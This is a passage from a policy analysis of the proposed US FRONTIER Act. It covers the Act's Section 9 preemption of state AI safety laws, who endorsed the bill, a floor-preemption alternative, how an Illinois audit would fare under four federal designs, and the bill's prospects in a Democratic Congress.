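The meaning of "new" could be disputed. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but California could reply that its obligations date from 2025 and are not new. All three laws would lose their main provisions if "new" means "additional to the federal rules", but would survive if it means "adopted after this Act". The second reading would preempt only later laws, which is nearly the opposite of what the sponsors describe, but a court would start with the text rather than their summary.

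Smaller models raise a similar problem. A state might want safety tests for a specialised biology model that took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Section 9 refers to any AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. If a court read the clause broadly, neither the state nor the federal government could require the tests under these rules.

The most practical difficulty is that Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its own requirement, and the federal one would not begin until 1 March 2028. IVO assessments would start even later, because the government would first have to write licensing rules and find a qualified IVO.

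Section 9 would also block a proposed requirement for independent evaluations in Massachusetts, where Trahan's district is, even if the state legislature passes it.

### Who supported the July bill

Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected endorsements within a week. Its *What They're Saying* quotes Bullock as calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Only weeks before, he had described the June draft as harmful overall, so his change of view is good evidence that the draft's main problem was its breadth.

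Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, liked the bill because it applies only to a handful of companies. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future praised its emergency powers. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also supported it.

Others on the list were more guarded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, which would close the one-year gap. The list came from a sponsor and leaves out opponents, so it shows only that the bill won over some critics.

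No AI developer is on the list, and neither are Public First Action, Leading the Future or Carson's group ARI. This does not mean they opposed the bill, but their published conditions give some idea of how well it suited them.

Anthropic could accept the scope of Section 9, which closely matches the tasks its framework would let Congress take over. Its demand for federal rules at least as strong as those it proposed is harder to meet. The bill lets the government suspend a model, one of the strongest measures Anthropic proposed. But it sets a computing threshold ten times as high as Anthropic's, lets a heavily funded laboratory without revenue avoid audits, and does not tie penalties to a company's size. On a literal reading of its demand, Anthropic should have asked for more before giving up state laws.

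OpenAI wanted a federal standard with audits, modelled on the three state laws, and the bill roughly provides that for large developers. The IVO system goes further and is closer to the frequent outside evaluations that OpenAI opposed in Massachusetts.

The bill would satisfy even the stricter reading of Public First Action's demand for "stronger safeguards", because it would let an official suspend a model, which no state law does. Leading the Future would get a single standard on only three subjects. States could still write different rules for chatbots and hiring, and those rules matter more than rules on catastrophic risk to many of the companies its investors own.

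### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Section 9 of the bill would have stopped any state from exceeding the federal standard on audits, transparency and incident reports, so her proposal was a large concession to the bill's critics.

A federal minimum also addresses Bullock's worry about future laws. If Congress set its standard in 2027 and AI became much more dangerous in 2028, a state could act without waiting for Congress to legislate again. But developers would not have the certainty of a single rulebook, because states could add any number of stricter rules. This is close to what supporters of preemption mean by a patchwork.

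The usual precedent for a federal minimum is pollution law. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act, which sets baseline federal standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. With limits on a factory chimney, it is often easy to tell which is stricter. A state limit of 80 tonnes of a pollutant a year, for example, is stricter than a federal limit of 100 tonnes.

A judge who had to decide whether the Massachusetts or the federal system was more protective would have no obvious way to weigh more frequent checks against stronger enforcement. Massachusetts's evaluations would take place every 120 days but could not stop a model. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would report every six months, and its findings could lead to an emergency order.

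Congress could ask courts to compare laws provision by provision. Massachusetts could then keep its 120-day schedule, and federal emergency orders would apply as well. This approach protects the public most but lets states add to every part of the federal system. Courts could instead compare each state law as a whole and uphold or reject all of it. A single clause might then decide the outcome, even if the rest of the law were much stronger or weaker.

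Some rules could also reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, a state might require developers to publish the full results of tests that measure whether their models can help people make biological weapons. Outside scientists could then check the work more easily, but the results could also help someone build a weapon. So both sides in a lawsuit could claim to be defending the more protective law.

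Congress would also have to say who decides whether a state law is protective enough. A court would act only after someone sued, perhaps years after the law took effect. The Commerce Department could decide sooner, but an administration hostile to state AI laws might approve very few of them. Illinois's law leaves a similar judgement to a state agency, the arrangement that most favours the states.

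### Illinois's audit under four federal designs

Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years is large under Illinois law and both federal bills, but not "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose the House moratorium had become law in July 2025, or one of the later designs takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the federal minimum uses the FRONTIER Act's rules.

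| Federal design | What happens to Illinois's audit | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 House moratorium | Illinois cannot enforce it until July 2035 | No audit before July 2035 |
| June 2026 draft | Illinois cannot enforce most or all of it until January 2030 | An IVO review every six months, starting by January 2028 |
| Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act | Illinois probably loses it permanently | A federal compliance audit every year, starting by January 2028 |
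| Floor | It stands if it is more protective than the federal audit | The federal audit, and Illinois's as well if that one stands |

The moratorium is the only design that would leave the developer without any audit. Under the June draft, the developer would face about four reviews in 2028 and 2029, compared with the two audits Illinois would have required. The reviewers would also judge whether the developer's framework was good enough.

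Section 9 would change little for this developer in practice. The sponsors copied much of Illinois's audit into the federal bill, including the test of compliance and the deadline for publishing a summary, and Illinois's attorney general could help enforce it. But the state would lose the ability to improve the audit later, for example by having the auditor judge the framework itself.

Another developer might escape audits entirely if it earned $600 million a year and had spent only $700 million on AI over three years. Illinois's law would require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the company would fall below the Act's $1 billion spending test. Section 9 would still stop Illinois from enforcing its own requirement. Under a floor, Illinois could continue to audit the company, since no federal audit would apply.

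For the first developer, the Illinois audit and the audit under the federal floor would be almost the same, so Illinois's requirement would be neither clearly weaker nor clearly stronger than the federal one. If Congress protected only state laws that are "more protective", Illinois's requirement might be preempted. If Congress protected laws that are "at least as protective", it would remain in force, and one auditor could probably do most of the work for both audits.

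### What Democratic control changes in January

The FRONTIER Act had made little formal progress by the autumn. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had received it the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

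From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote, which makes another moratorium without federal rules very unlikely. But they cannot enact a federal minimum alone, because it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

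Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor would let states add as many burdens as they liked, so he would have an obvious reason to veto it. Three House Republicans put their names to such a bill in July, far fewer than an override would require. A law that both Trump and a Democratic Congress could accept would probably look more like Section 9, with strong federal rules on catastrophic risk and a ceiling on a few subjects. It might also include a sunset clause or a later starting date to win over supporters of state laws.

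The annual defence bill offers another route, as it did for supporters of preemption in 2025. A president who would veto an AI bill may hesitate to veto a defence bill that also covers military pay and weapons programmes. But Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. A federal minimum for AI would need similar support from both parties to survive a veto.

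A stalemate in Congress favours the states. While it lasts, California, New York and Illinois can enforce their laws, Massachusetts can add its own, and the first Illinois audits will fall due in 2028. Each state law that takes effect gives developers that want a single national standard more reason to accept strict federal rules.
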